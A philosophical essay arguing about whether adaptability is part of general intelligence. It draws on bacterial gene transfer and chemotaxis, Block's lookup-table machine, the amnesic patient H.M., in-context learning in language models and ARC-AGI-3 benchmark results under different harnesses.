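Bacteria can gain new abilities from other bacteria as well as from their own mutations. In conjugation, one cell passes a copy of some of its DNA to another, often as a small ring called a plasmid, which may carry genes for resisting antibiotics. The transfer usually takes minutes. The receiving cell gains the ability within its own lifetime and can pass it on to its descendants.

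Chemical signals between cells affect when bacteria transfer DNA. Pessione describes how, in *Enterococcus faecalis*, the receiving cell releases a substance that switches on the donor's transfer machinery. Running this machinery uses a lot of a cell's resources and makes the cell more vulnerable to some viruses. Only about 0.1% to 1% of potential donors are ready to transfer DNA. Bacteria also release tiny bubbles of membrane that can carry DNA to other cells.

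Gene transfer doesn't fit neatly under regulation, learning or evolution. It makes a lasting change to an individual cell, as learning does, but the cell receives an ability that already evolved elsewhere. How far it can extend a cell's range depends on which genes neighbouring cells have.

### Whether a single bacterium learns

*E. coli* retains traces of earlier conditions. *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments* reports an experiment in which cells adjusted faster to an environment if they had been in it before. One reason is that some proteins last a long time and pass to the daughter cells. If a cell has 1,000 copies of a lactose pump and makes no more, each daughter gets about 500, and after seven divisions each descendant has about eight. A descendant that meets lactose before the pumps run out can start taking it in without first making new ones.

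Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, contrasts a broad sense, in which any change of behaviour due to experience is learning, with a narrow one that requires conditioning like that of Pavlov's dogs or an ability to change the rules behind one's behaviour. The leftover pumps count as learning in the broad sense, as does a process Pessione mentions, in which a group of genes, once active, boosts its own activity. Neither process forms a link between two events that the cell's ancestors had not already linked.

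The evidence of learning is better in larger single-celled organisms than in bacteria. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism that can grow to a millimetre or more, contracts when something taps it, but mostly stops contracting after many harmless taps. This is habituation, one of the simplest kinds of learning, and is different from conditioning.

Tovazzi and colleagues simulated swimmers learning chemotaxis from scratch. The swimmers began with random runs and tumbles and got a reward each time they found a target. At first they succeeded in about 0.6% of attempts. After a million attempts, swimmers that could sense whether they were getting closer succeeded 99% of the time, while those that sensed only their current distance succeeded about 20% of the time. The first group was close to its best after 100,000 attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, that would take more than eleven days,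 whereas *E. coli* can divide in under an hour. A different learning method might be faster, but the result fits the biological evidence that *E. coli* inherits this strategy rather than learning it.

| Mechanism | What adapts | How fast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to baseline in chemotaxis | The cell, by regulation | Seconds to about ten minutes | About five orders of magnitude in concentration, but few kinds of chemical |
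| Switching between sugars | The cell, by regulation | Minutes to hours | Foods for which it already has genes |
| Leftover proteins | The cell and its near descendants | Lasts for several generations | Conditions met recently |
| Anticipation | The lineage forms the link and the cell uses it | Hundreds of generations to form or lose, under an hour to start using | Sequences of events that recur in the habitat |
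| Mutation and selection | The lineage | Days to years | New foods, drugs and strategies, if mutations can produce them |
| Gene transfer | The receiving cell and its descendants | Usually minutes to hours | Abilities that nearby cells already have |

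## What the example of bacteria proves

The argument from bacteria has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Bacteria are adaptable.
2. Bacteria are not general.
3. Therefore, adaptability is not intrinsic to generality.

Both premises seem true, though they are more complicated than they look. *E. coli* can follow a food gradient, switch from one sugar to another and evolve resistance to a drug within days, but it can't add, draw or build a shed. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "intrinsic" means.

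### Similar arguments in print

The closest published argument is about agency, the capacity to act towards a goal. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata, but that they lack full-blown cognition because they don't respond to the world in the open-ended way that thinking agents do. Those are roughly the two premises of the argument from bacteria, but Fulda concludes from them that something can be an agent without thinking, and doesn't address generality.

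Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, draws a milder conclusion from cockroaches than the one drawn from bacteria. Cockroaches have existed for about 300 million years, so he considers them highly adaptive, at least as a species, but intelligent only in a more limited sense than people usually mean. He still thinks intelligence is a matter of adaptation, but he thinks cockroaches show that "adaptation" needs a broader meaning.

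*Is cancer an intelligent species?* (Nicolazzo, Francescangeli and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with cephalocarids, tiny crustaceans that have lived in the sea for 250 million years, and then with a single molecule, haemoglobin. This protein carries oxygen in the blood and has two shapes, one of which holds oxygen more tightly. It switches between them as the oxygen level around it changes, which helps it pick up oxygen in the lungs and release it in the muscles. Nicolazzo and colleagues call this refined adaptive behaviour but not a sign of molecular intelligence.

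The biologist Ernst Mayr and the physicist Stephen Hawking both argued that survival doesn't require intelligence. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr said the search for intelligent life on other planets was very unlikely to succeed. For about 2 billion years, the only life on Earth was bacteria and their relatives. None of their 50 to 100 lineages led to intelligence, and millions of species today, he wrote, "get along fine without high intelligence". In *Life in the Universe* (1996), Hawking doubted that intelligence has any long-term survival value, since bacteria will live on even if humans wipe out all other life.

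Not all of these examples are about adaptability. Surviving for 300 million years shows that a lineage has been adapted to its surroundings, but it may have changed little if those surroundings stayed the same. One illustration in the Mayr and Sagan debate shows a fossil cyanobacterium about 950 million years old that looks much like a living one. Cockroaches are therefore weak support for the first premise. Drug resistance and sugar-switching are much stronger support because the bacteria change and do better as a result.

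### Three conclusions to keep apart

There are four possible combinations of adaptability and generality, and an example of each would count against different claims.

| Kind of system | Claims that one example would refute |
|---|---|
| Adaptable and general | None of these |
| Adaptable but not general | "Adaptability is enough for generality"; "adaptability comes only from generality" |
| General but not adaptable | "Generality requires adaptability"; "generality always produces adaptability" |
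| Neither | None of these |

If both premises are true, bacteria belong in the second row. Adaptability is then not enough for generality, so the two can't be the same thing, which rules out the strongest form of the constitutive view. Bennett could avoid this conclusion only by denying the first premise. His rule ranks systems by the tasks they complete, so a bacterium that completes few tasks can't be very adaptable in his sense, however fast it changes.

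Adaptability could still be part of generality even if some adaptable things aren't general, just as bread needs flour even though pancakes contain it too. If bacteria aren't general, they can't be a counterexample to the claim that every general system is adaptable. A counterexample would have to be a general system that isn't adaptable, as in the third row.

Bacteria also count against the view that adaptability is only a consequence of generality, which people sometimes adopt after giving up the constitutive view because of the same example. Bacteria lack generality but are very adaptable, so adaptability can't come only from generality. They can't have inherited it from a more general ancestor either, since on Mayr's timeline only simple cells existed for the first 2 billion years of life.

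Bacteria don't rule out a weaker form of the consequence view. Breadth might make some systems adaptable even if bacteria became adaptable in another way. Legg and Hutter need only claim that systems that succeed in very many environments will be adaptable, and bacteria are no evidence against that.

Comparing bacteria with dogs also suggests that generality is not simply adaptability, because a more adaptable system can be less general. *E. coli* can evolve resistance to a new poison faster than any population of dogs could, but a dog can do many more kinds of thing than a bacterium.

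Part of the bacteria's lead comes from how quickly they breed, though. The population that evolved to eat citrate took about 31,500 generations to do so. At 25 years a generation, the same number would take humans nearly 800,000 years. Anyone comparing the adaptability of dogs and bacteria has to choose whether to count by year or by generation, and bacteria look much less remarkable when counted by generation.

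### Counting only what an individual learns

A defender of the constitutive view can reply that bacteria show the wrong kind of adaptation. Wang distinguishes two kinds in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Roughly, intelligence corresponds to changes within an individual that depend on its experience, and evolution to changes within a species that don't. He counts both as adaptation because in both cases only the changes that help the system achieve its goals last. He describes the changes from intelligence as more gradual and cautious, and those from evolution as more radical and abrupt. Neither is better in general, since they suit different situations.

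A mutation that protects a cell from an antibiotic can occur when no antibiotic is present. An antibiotic introduced later determines which cells survive. By contrast, a student who gets a sum wrong and tries another method has changed because of the mistake.

The contrast is less sharp for a whole lineage because, even if mutations arise at random, selection affects which ones persist. In Lenski's experiment, earlier mutations seem to have made citrate use more likely to evolve. Wang's distinction therefore depends heavily on its restriction to individuals.

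That restriction excludes drug resistance, citrate use and the evolved link between warmth and low oxygen. Chemotaxis is harder to exclude, because Wang expects an adaptive system's response to a problem to depend on its experience, and *E. coli*'s response does. At 100 units of an attractant, a cell tumbles less than usual for a while if it came from 50 units, and more if it came from 200. But Wang also expects an adaptive system to get better at solving its problems, and in the standard models a cell climbs gradients no better after an hour's practice.

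Lyon describes an experiment that comes closer to meeting his requirement. Researchers kept some *E. coli* short of phosphate, an essential nutrient, for 45 minutes and then gave them plenty for an hour. When phosphate became scarce again, these cells started making an enzyme for scavenging it sooner than cells that had always had plenty. The first shortage had apparently led them to build up the proteins that detect low phosphate. An individual's experience (or its mother's) therefore improved its response, though only to a shortage of a single nutrient.

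So Wang, who restricts adaptation to learning, can reasonably say that bacteria are hardly adaptable in his sense, which would make the first premise false. He didn't invent the restriction to exclude bacteria. But the argument needs only one adaptable thing that isn't general, and a spam filter qualifies because it learns to do a single job.

### Changing the surroundings as well as oneself

Sternberg relies instead on the broad sense of "adaptation", which also covers shaping one's environment or selecting a better one. He says cockroaches can do some shaping and selecting, but far less than more intelligent species.

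Bacteria select better environments through chemotaxis. They also shape their environment, and have changed the Earth more than any human engineering project has. Slijepcevic, in *The Astrobiological Cat*, credits them with putting oxygen into the atmosphere and making the planet fit for other organisms.

Nicolazzo and colleagues also use a broader notion, with four parts: changing one's shape, changing one's metabolism, changing the environment, and adapting collectively, as penguins do when they huddle for warmth. They argue that cancer cells travelling in the blood do all four. They mean "intelligent" as a metaphor, but if their biology is right, tumour cells pass a test much like the one meant to exclude cockroaches.

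People can shape their surroundings in many more ways than bacteria can. People in a town that keeps flooding can build a wall, dredge the river, move uphill or pass a law against paving over gardens. Cyanobacteria changed the whole atmosphere, but with only one chemical process. Broad adaptation separates people from bacteria only if it includes this variety, which is a kind of breadth.

Another reason Sternberg connects intelligence with adaptation is that he thinks intelligence tests now measure something that has little to do with adaptation. People with high scores help to build nuclear weapons and pollute the air, and he cites an estimate that air pollution kills about 4.2 million people a year. He compares them to the people of Krypton, Superman's home planet, who ignored a scientist's warning that their planet was about to explode. "Adaptive intelligence", in his sense, requires behaviour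 that helps the species or its genes to survive.

Survival is an awkward standard for anyone who wants to rank people above bacteria. If Hawking is right that bacteria would outlive us, they meet it better than we do. The standard also makes intelligence depend on the outcome, whereas adaptability is a capacity, and an asteroid could wipe out even a very adaptable species.

Sternberg's case also doesn't show that breadth and adaptability are separate, because by "general intelligence" he means the factor behind test scores. In one of his examples, Yup'ik children in Alaska can drive a dog sled for scores of miles across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, while most of their teachers would die in the attempt. This shows that a school test misses important skills. But the children have learned to live on the tundra and the teachers haven't, so the example doesn't show which group would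 adapt better to a place new to both.

### Adapting in many domains

A definition could require breadth explicitly by describing general intelligence as the ability to adapt in many different domains. This would exclude the spam filter and probably the bacterium. Wang's full definition has a similar requirement, because his systems must accept any task that someone can present to them.

Defenders of the constitutive view now have to specify *general* adaptability, which looks circular because they meant to explain generality in terms of adaptability. If "general" means the same thing in both places, they have defined generality as adaptability that is general, which doesn't explain what generality is.

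A polyglot is a person who speaks many languages. That definition includes breadth, but it isn't circular, because people can count languages without knowing what a polyglot is. General intelligence could likewise be the ability to adapt in many domains, if there is a way to count domains without first knowing which systems are general.

Adaptability then can't be the whole of generality, just as speaking a language isn't enough to make someone a polyglot. A general system has to adapt across a wide range of domains. Theorists on the other side also include a range, since Legg and Hutter add up success over many environments. So the two sides disagree about whether to count the domains in which a system can already succeed or those in which it could come to succeed. If bacteria score low by either measure, their example can't help decide which to use.

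The definition does become circular if someone adjusts the domains to get the right answer. Bacteria respond to sugars, amino acids, oxygen, acidity, temperature, light and other microbes, and Lyon adds that they can even detect tiny inert beads. Fulda (2013), in *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, says they respond appropriately "across a wide range of conditions". Someone could group all of these into a single domain, staying alive in a liquid. If their only reason is that bacteria obviously aren't general, they have used the second premise to draw up the list that is supposed to support it.

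Some bacteria also have a much broader range of abilities than others. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, has three of the simplest type of signalling system and, by Lyon's account, none of at least one other type. *Myxococcus xanthus*, which lives in soil, has 687 signalling systems of all kinds. It hunts in packs, lures faster prey with chemicals and forms fruiting bodies with other cells. Lyon mentions a formula for "bacterial IQ" based on genome size and the share of the genome devoted to signalling. The formula measures equipment rather than success, but it suggests that generality is a matter of degree even among bacteria.

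A fair test would fix the list before anyone saw the results. Suppose a tester invents 50 arbitrary pairings, such as a blue light before food or a sour taste before heat, and counts how many an individual learns to use. A person would learn most of them, but a single *E. coli* cell would probably learn none, because there is little evidence that a bacterium can form a link its ancestors hadn't formed. The second premise would then be based on a test result instead of a definition.

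### The cell and the lineage

The first premise is most convincing when applied to lineages, and the second when applied to cells. But a lineage can have a property that its cells lack, just as a cricket club can be two hundred years old without having any members of that age. The argument therefore works only if both premises are about the same thing.

A single bacterium very plausibly lacks general intelligence. It does adapt if regulation counts as adapting, since regulation is most of what a cell does. But then haemoglobin is a simpler example of adaptability without general intelligence, and perhaps a thermostat is too. Bacteria seemed so impressive largely because of what they can evolve, but individual cells don't evolve.

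If both premises are about a lineage, the first is clearly true. One can check the second by giving a lineage the test of 50 pairings. *E. coli* evolved to use a sugar as a warning of weedkiller in about 850 generations. At that rate, evolving responses to all 50 pairings, one at a time, would take 42,500 generations, or about 18 years at the pace of Lenski's laboratory. The lineage might well evolve the right response to many of them, at least where its cells could detect the signal.

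The lineage wouldn't keep these links, however. *E. coli* loses such links within a few hundred generations when the two events stop going together, so the first link would be gone long before the lineage reached the fiftieth. By the end, the bacteria would be well adapted to a handful of pairings at most, whereas a person who had learned all 50 would probably still know most of them.

The lineage could therefore come to do a wide range of things, although it can do only a few at any one time. This is the best version of the bacteria argument for a theorist who defines generality by present success, because both premises are true of the same lineage. A theorist who defines generality by potential has much less reason to accept the second premise.

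Writers on microbial intelligence often move between two levels, the individual cell and the lineage. Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, present the link between warmth and low oxygen as associative learning, although the lineage acquired it rather than any individual cell. Steinert (2014), in *Pathogen intelligence*, explicitly extends intelligence to adaptations that last longer than an individual's life. He points out that the type of pathogen that leaves a host usually differs genetically from the type that entered. This can happen without any cell changing, if the original type dies out and a rarer one multiplies.

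### Whether bacteria think

A growing literature attributes cognition or intelligence to bacteria, which might seem to undermine the second premise. Lyon finds all eight capacities of a basic cognitive "toolkit" in well-studied bacteria: sensing, telling good conditions from bad ones, behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, combining signals, and communication. She also objects that scientists judge cognition against a single species, which they don't do with other biological functions. The study of respiration no doubt began with human breathing, but biologists traced it to a chemical process that takes place in every kind of cell, and they accept that bacteria respire without lungs.

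Westerhoff and colleagues similarly propose that all forms of life show at least some features of intelligence if the words "human" and "brain" are removed from its definition. These features include robust adaptation, such as the return to baseline in chemotaxis, and decision-making. In a population of *Bacillus subtilis*, random changes in the amount of one protein push some cells past a threshold, after which they can take up DNA from their surroundings. Because only some cells do this, the population spreads its risk. Westerhoff and colleagues add that a virus arguably makes a decision too, when it either kills its host cell or remains inside it.

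These authors mostly include adaptation in their definitions of intelligence. Steinert defines "minimal intelligence" as acquiring, storing, modifying and carrying out "adaptive processes that promote biological fitness". Lyon gives each mental capacity a narrow and a broad meaning. Her narrow meaning of problem-solving is rational decision-making and abstract thought, while her broad one includes adaptability, so under it an adaptable bacterium counts as a problem-solver almost automatically.

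Critics think this changes the subject. The blog post *do bacteria think* argues that bacteria "do not solve problems or learn" but adapt to changes with machinery that evolved for the purpose. The philosopher Fred Adams has given the most detailed version of the criticism, which Sims describes and tries to answer in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Adams holds that cognition requires concepts. Someone who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing an increase in the average energy of the air's molecules, because that is what warmth is. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Adams believes that bacteria have nothing like such thoughts, only sensory information and hardwired responses to it. In *The Mark of the Cognitive*, Adams and Garrison connect cognition with actions that can be explained by the agent's reasons.

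Sims accepts that cognition must involve states that are about something, but not that it must involve concepts. Cognitive scientists study plenty of behaviour that doesn't seem to need concepts. A baseball player can catch a high ball by moving so that it stays in a steady position in his view, without working out where it will land. Sims thinks Adams would be arguing in a circle if he replied that such research isn't really about cognition, because he would be using his criterion to choose the research that was supposed to justify it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, also reject Adams's view, mainly on the grounds that plants behave like animals in many ways.

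Sims grades cognition by how far ahead an organism's internal states let it prepare. This seems better than a single cut-off, but it measures only foresight. A cell that prepares hours in advance for low oxygen, and for nothing else, has a fair amount of foresight but very little breadth.

Having the toolkit also doesn't show how many kinds of problem an organism can deal with. A guard dog and a concert pianist both sense, remember, learn, anticipate and communicate, but we can't infer the range of either's abilities from that. Even if Lyon is right about all eight capacities, bacteria could still deal with only a few kinds of problem. So people can accept the second premise, that bacteria aren't general, whatever they decide about cognition.

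### Evolution as a problem-solver

Slijepcevic goes further than Lyon and treats evolution as a cognitive process. Bacteria all over the world exchange genes, and he borrows the microbiologist Sorin Sonea's idea that this amounts to a planetary "free market". A lineage that needs a particular gene will find it somewhere and acquire it. Sonea thought of the whole network as a sort of natural mind, and Slijepcevic concludes that Mayr was wrong to call bacteria stupid.

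Countless lineages have died out because they lacked something another lineage had, so "will find it" is too optimistic. But evolution has produced solutions to a wide range of problems, including wings, sonar, antifreeze and nests, and Mayr notes that eyes and the ability to give off light have each evolved independently scores of times.

All of these are answers to the same problem, how to leave more descendants, but that problem is broad because almost any trait can determine which organisms leave more of them. A plant breeder can make it depend on the colour of a petal, and Kargeti and colleagues made it depend on spreading through jelly. A more serious limit is that evolution can't plan, so each step has to survive on its own. The bacteria in that experiment never recovered from losing a core part such as CheA, which an engineer would have known to put back.

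If evolution is nevertheless a broad problem-solver, the example no longer counts against the constitutive view, because the process that adapts most widely also has the widest range of results. But this breadth belongs to life as a whole, including elephants and oak trees, and not to any one kind of bacterium.

How broad a lineage is also depends on where one says it ends. Slijepcevic, following the biologist Lynn Margulis, holds that all plants and animals descend from microbes that merged. Mayr treated the first cell with a nucleus as a new beginning, so he could say that none of the early lineages led to intelligence. Without that break, the descendants of those early cells include humans.

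## Whether a system can be general without adapting

The example of bacteria doesn't test the claim that a system must be able to adapt to be general. A general system that can't adapt would refute that claim. Philosophers have imagined such a system, and there are a few real candidates, including people with amnesia and computer models whose parameters never change after training.

### Block's machine

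In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When a person types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

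This machine would seem to learn. Suppose someone spends ten minutes explaining a card game she has just invented, then asks which card to play from a certain hand. The list includes conversations that contain her exact explanation, followed by a reply that fits her rules. If she had explained different rules, the machine would have used another part of the list and given another reply.

The same trick works for any learner. A learner starts in some state s₀, updates its state after each observation by a rule u, and chooses its action from its state by a rule g. After three observations, its action is

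a₃ = g(u(u(u(s₀, o₁), o₂), o₃))

Once the starting state and both rules are fixed, the right-hand side depends only on the observations o₁, o₂ and o₃. Someone could therefore calculate the action for every possible sequence of observations in advance and store it in a table. (For a learner that acts partly at random, the table would store the probability of each action.) The table would behave exactly as the learner does until its entries run out. Matching the agent that searched ten levers over 100 pulls would take only 955 entries.

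Block thinks his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

How we classify the machine depends on whether we judge it by its behaviour or by what produces that behaviour. Its behaviour is as general and as adaptable as Aunt Bertha's, since it does whatever a learner would do. But nothing inside it changes except its place in the list, so by its inner workings it isn't adaptable, and if Block is right it isn't intelligent either. The machine is general without being adaptable only if we judge generality by behaviour and adaptability by inner workings. That combination isn't unreasonable, but a defender of the constitutive view can agree with Block that the machine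 is no more intelligent than a toaster.

Agreeing with Block doesn't establish the constitutive view, though. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which he suggests might involve principles of problem solving or learning. A machine that never learned anything but reasoned its way to each reply from fixed rules might have enough of this richness to satisfy him. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his explanation, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, explains its lack of intelligence.

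Nobody could build the machine. If the person had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, 30 turns would allow 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ sequences, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This matters a good deal to the consequence view, which is a claim about how broad success comes about in practice, though not to Block's argument, which is about what the word "intelligence" means. Block's example shows that a system could in principle succeed very broadly without learning, but it leaves open whether any system small enough to exist could do so.

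### Experts with nothing left to learn

A more modest candidate is a system that already knows enough for every problem it meets. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin call this a Resilient Expert and give bee navigation as an example. Bees use landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light (which helps on overcast days) and a running record of their own speed and direction. If one method fails, a bee can use another, so it is rarely unable to navigate.

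The bee may well be intelligent, but it isn't much of an example of generality, because all four methods serve a single task. It can also adapt, since it has to learn the landmarks around its own hive. Crosby and Shevlin recognise that the example covers only one task, and they ask the reader to imagine an expert with just as much knowledge in every domain. That expert would certainly be general, but it might still be able to adapt, even if it never had to.

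If the imagined expert couldn't learn, it would know enough only while the world stayed much the same. Crosby and Shevlin also describe its resilience as a hard-won achievement, so learning, evolution or design must have supplied its knowledge. But that concerns the expert's past, and if adaptability is part of general intelligence, the expert must be adaptable now to be generally intelligent.

Their other example is the Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. He is nearly the opposite of general, because he is highly capable in one field and helpless in most others. Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because without our culture and technology we would struggle to find food or build a shelter. But an accountant stranded on an island who can't catch fish at first may learn to within days. Both examples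 were meant to show that Wang's definition leaves out some intelligent systems, and they show this better than they show that a system can be general without adapting.

### Amnesia and ageing

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy who became known in research as H.M. The operation reduced his seizures, but afterwards he could hardly form any lasting memories of new facts or events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. He scored 67 on a memory scale where, as with IQ, about 100 is average.

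H.M. could still adjust to something new while he kept his mind on it. He followed the instructions for tests he had never seen and held ordinary conversations. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he did so for 15 minutes by going over a chain of sums that linked the digits. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten the number and didn't know that anyone had given him one.

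He could also learn some skills that lasted. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which most people find awkward at first. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, though each day he did not remember having tried it. Years later he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation, and he knew a few facts about people who had become famous after it.

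So H.M. had lost most of one kind of lasting learning, but he kept another kind and could still adjust in the short term. His case shows that someone can lose most of the ability to learn new facts and still do well on a varied test of intelligence, but he isn't an example of a person without adaptability. He would have lost most of one of the ten abilities on the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

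How general H.M. was also depends on how long the tasks last. An intelligence test takes an hour or two and consists of short problems. He could do those, but he couldn't have run a shop, where he would have needed to remember what he ordered last week and which customers owed him money. He needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A test made up only of short tasks would miss nearly all of his impairment.

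Ordinary ageing separates learning from knowledge less sharply. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, used to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which consists of what people have already learned. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) compared people of different ages using online tests taken by tens of thousands. Speed at matching symbols to numbers peaked in the late teens, while vocabulary kept rising into the sixties. Each age group consisted of different people with different schooling, so ageing may not explain all of the contrast, but other studies have found the same general pattern.

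A retired doctor may be able to deal with more kinds of problem than she could at 20, even though she now takes longer to learn to use a new phone. If generality were speed of learning, she would have become less general throughout her career. This is a reason not to equate the two, but it doesn't show that a system can be general without being adaptable, because she still learns, only more slowly.

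### Language models with fixed parameters

A large language model has billions of parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to text. Developers adjust these during training and usually leave them fixed once people are using the model. This makes language models the most important real examples of systems that might be general without adapting.

But they can get better at a task during a conversation. Suppose a user types "3 gives 7, 5 gives 11, 10 gives 21" and asks what 6 gives. A model that has never seen this list can work out that the rule is to double the number and add one, and answer 13. If the user then says that the rule has changed and supplies new examples, the answers change too. This is in-context learning, and it requires no change to the parameters, because the model calculates each new word from the entire text so far:

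next word = f(θ, context)

Here θ stands for the parameters, which stay the same, while the context grows with every exchange.

This resembles Block's machine in form, because a fixed list and a growing history also determine each of that machine's replies, but the two produce their replies differently. A vocabulary of only 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, and no model has nearly enough parameters to store a reply to each, so a model has to calculate its replies by some more general method.

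Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is really learning. Sceptics think that examples only help a model identify which of its existing skills to use. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found some evidence for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models examples of classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. The models did almost as well as they had with the correct labels, so they can't have been learning the task from the labels.

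In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples, marking every positive review negative and vice versa. Small models mostly kept using the labels' usual meanings. The largest models followed the swapped labels, which they could have picked up only from the examples. So the sceptical view fits some cases of in-context learning but not all.

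The other objection is that the improvement doesn't last, since the model returns to its earlier state when the conversation ends. This makes in-context learning more like H.M.'s memory of the number 584 than his skill at tracing the star. It is still more than a swimming bacterium's regulation, which doesn't improve with practice. The definition of adaptability requires a system to change so that it does better, but doesn't require the improvement to last. I therefore think in-context learning counts, provided that "the system" includes the text the model is working from, because the parameters alone don't adapt.

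### Games without instructions

A test of whether models can deal with something new has to use material that wasn't in their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of computer games built for this purpose. The foundation follows the approach of its co-founder François Chollet by defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

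In each game the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can take a handful of actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trying things. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also ran players that acted at random for a million steps, to make sure that nobody could beat a level by luck, except perhaps the easy introductory one.

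The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. A player is penalized for wasted actions but not for thinking. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%.

Scores rose very quickly after that. By July the best of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had reached 7.8%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can see of its earlier turns. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. With that harness, one version of Astra used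 fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

The latest results show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon under both arrangements.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

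The parameters are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from what the model has available as it plays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving the model with a record of its moves but not its reasons for them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

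This suggests that much of a model's success in an unfamiliar game depends on building up knowledge as it plays. However, the two arrangements differ in more than one way. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so some of the gap may come from putting a model in a situation it wasn't trained for.

With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness that preserves reasoning, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" turns off private reasoning, there was little of it to preserve, and most of the benefit must have come from a better record of the game itself.

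A better way of working can have a similar effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a small program, test it against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, with its parameters unchanged. The researchers replayed the games that went badly and kept the better score, which raised the result. The program grows and improves during play, so it is reasonable to say that something adapts, even though the network doesn't.

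This evidence doesn't make language models an example of generality without adaptability, because they do best on new games when they can adapt most freely within each one, and their scores fall when the harness limits this adaptation. But a model that has worked out one game keeps nothing from it for the next, so its line on Wang's graph would rise within each game and stay flat from game to game.

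The games may also have been less new to the models than the scores suggest. The designers believe that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, though nobody had told it the code. If something similar has happened with the games, the models had less to learn than a person did. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra is generally intelligent.

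### Whether general intelligence is already here

Some people think language models became generally intelligent well before they could play these games. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argued that current models meet it by reasonable standards. They pointed out that we judge other people by their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument and prints philosophers' responses.

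This view is based on breadth, as its treatment of learning shows. Chen and his colleagues consider the objection that models need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language, and answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but the comparison only addresses how fast a system learned in the past. A defender of the constitutive view also wants to know whether it can learn now. The slow master can presumably still learn a new opening. If he couldn't, he would play just as well today but slowly fall behind as other players found ways to beat him.

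The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table would also meet the definition, and that nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks it doesn't matter that the table would be impossibly large. His objection repeats Block's argument, which works against any definition that mentions only performance. It doesn't show that language models are like the table, and their much smaller size suggests that they aren't.

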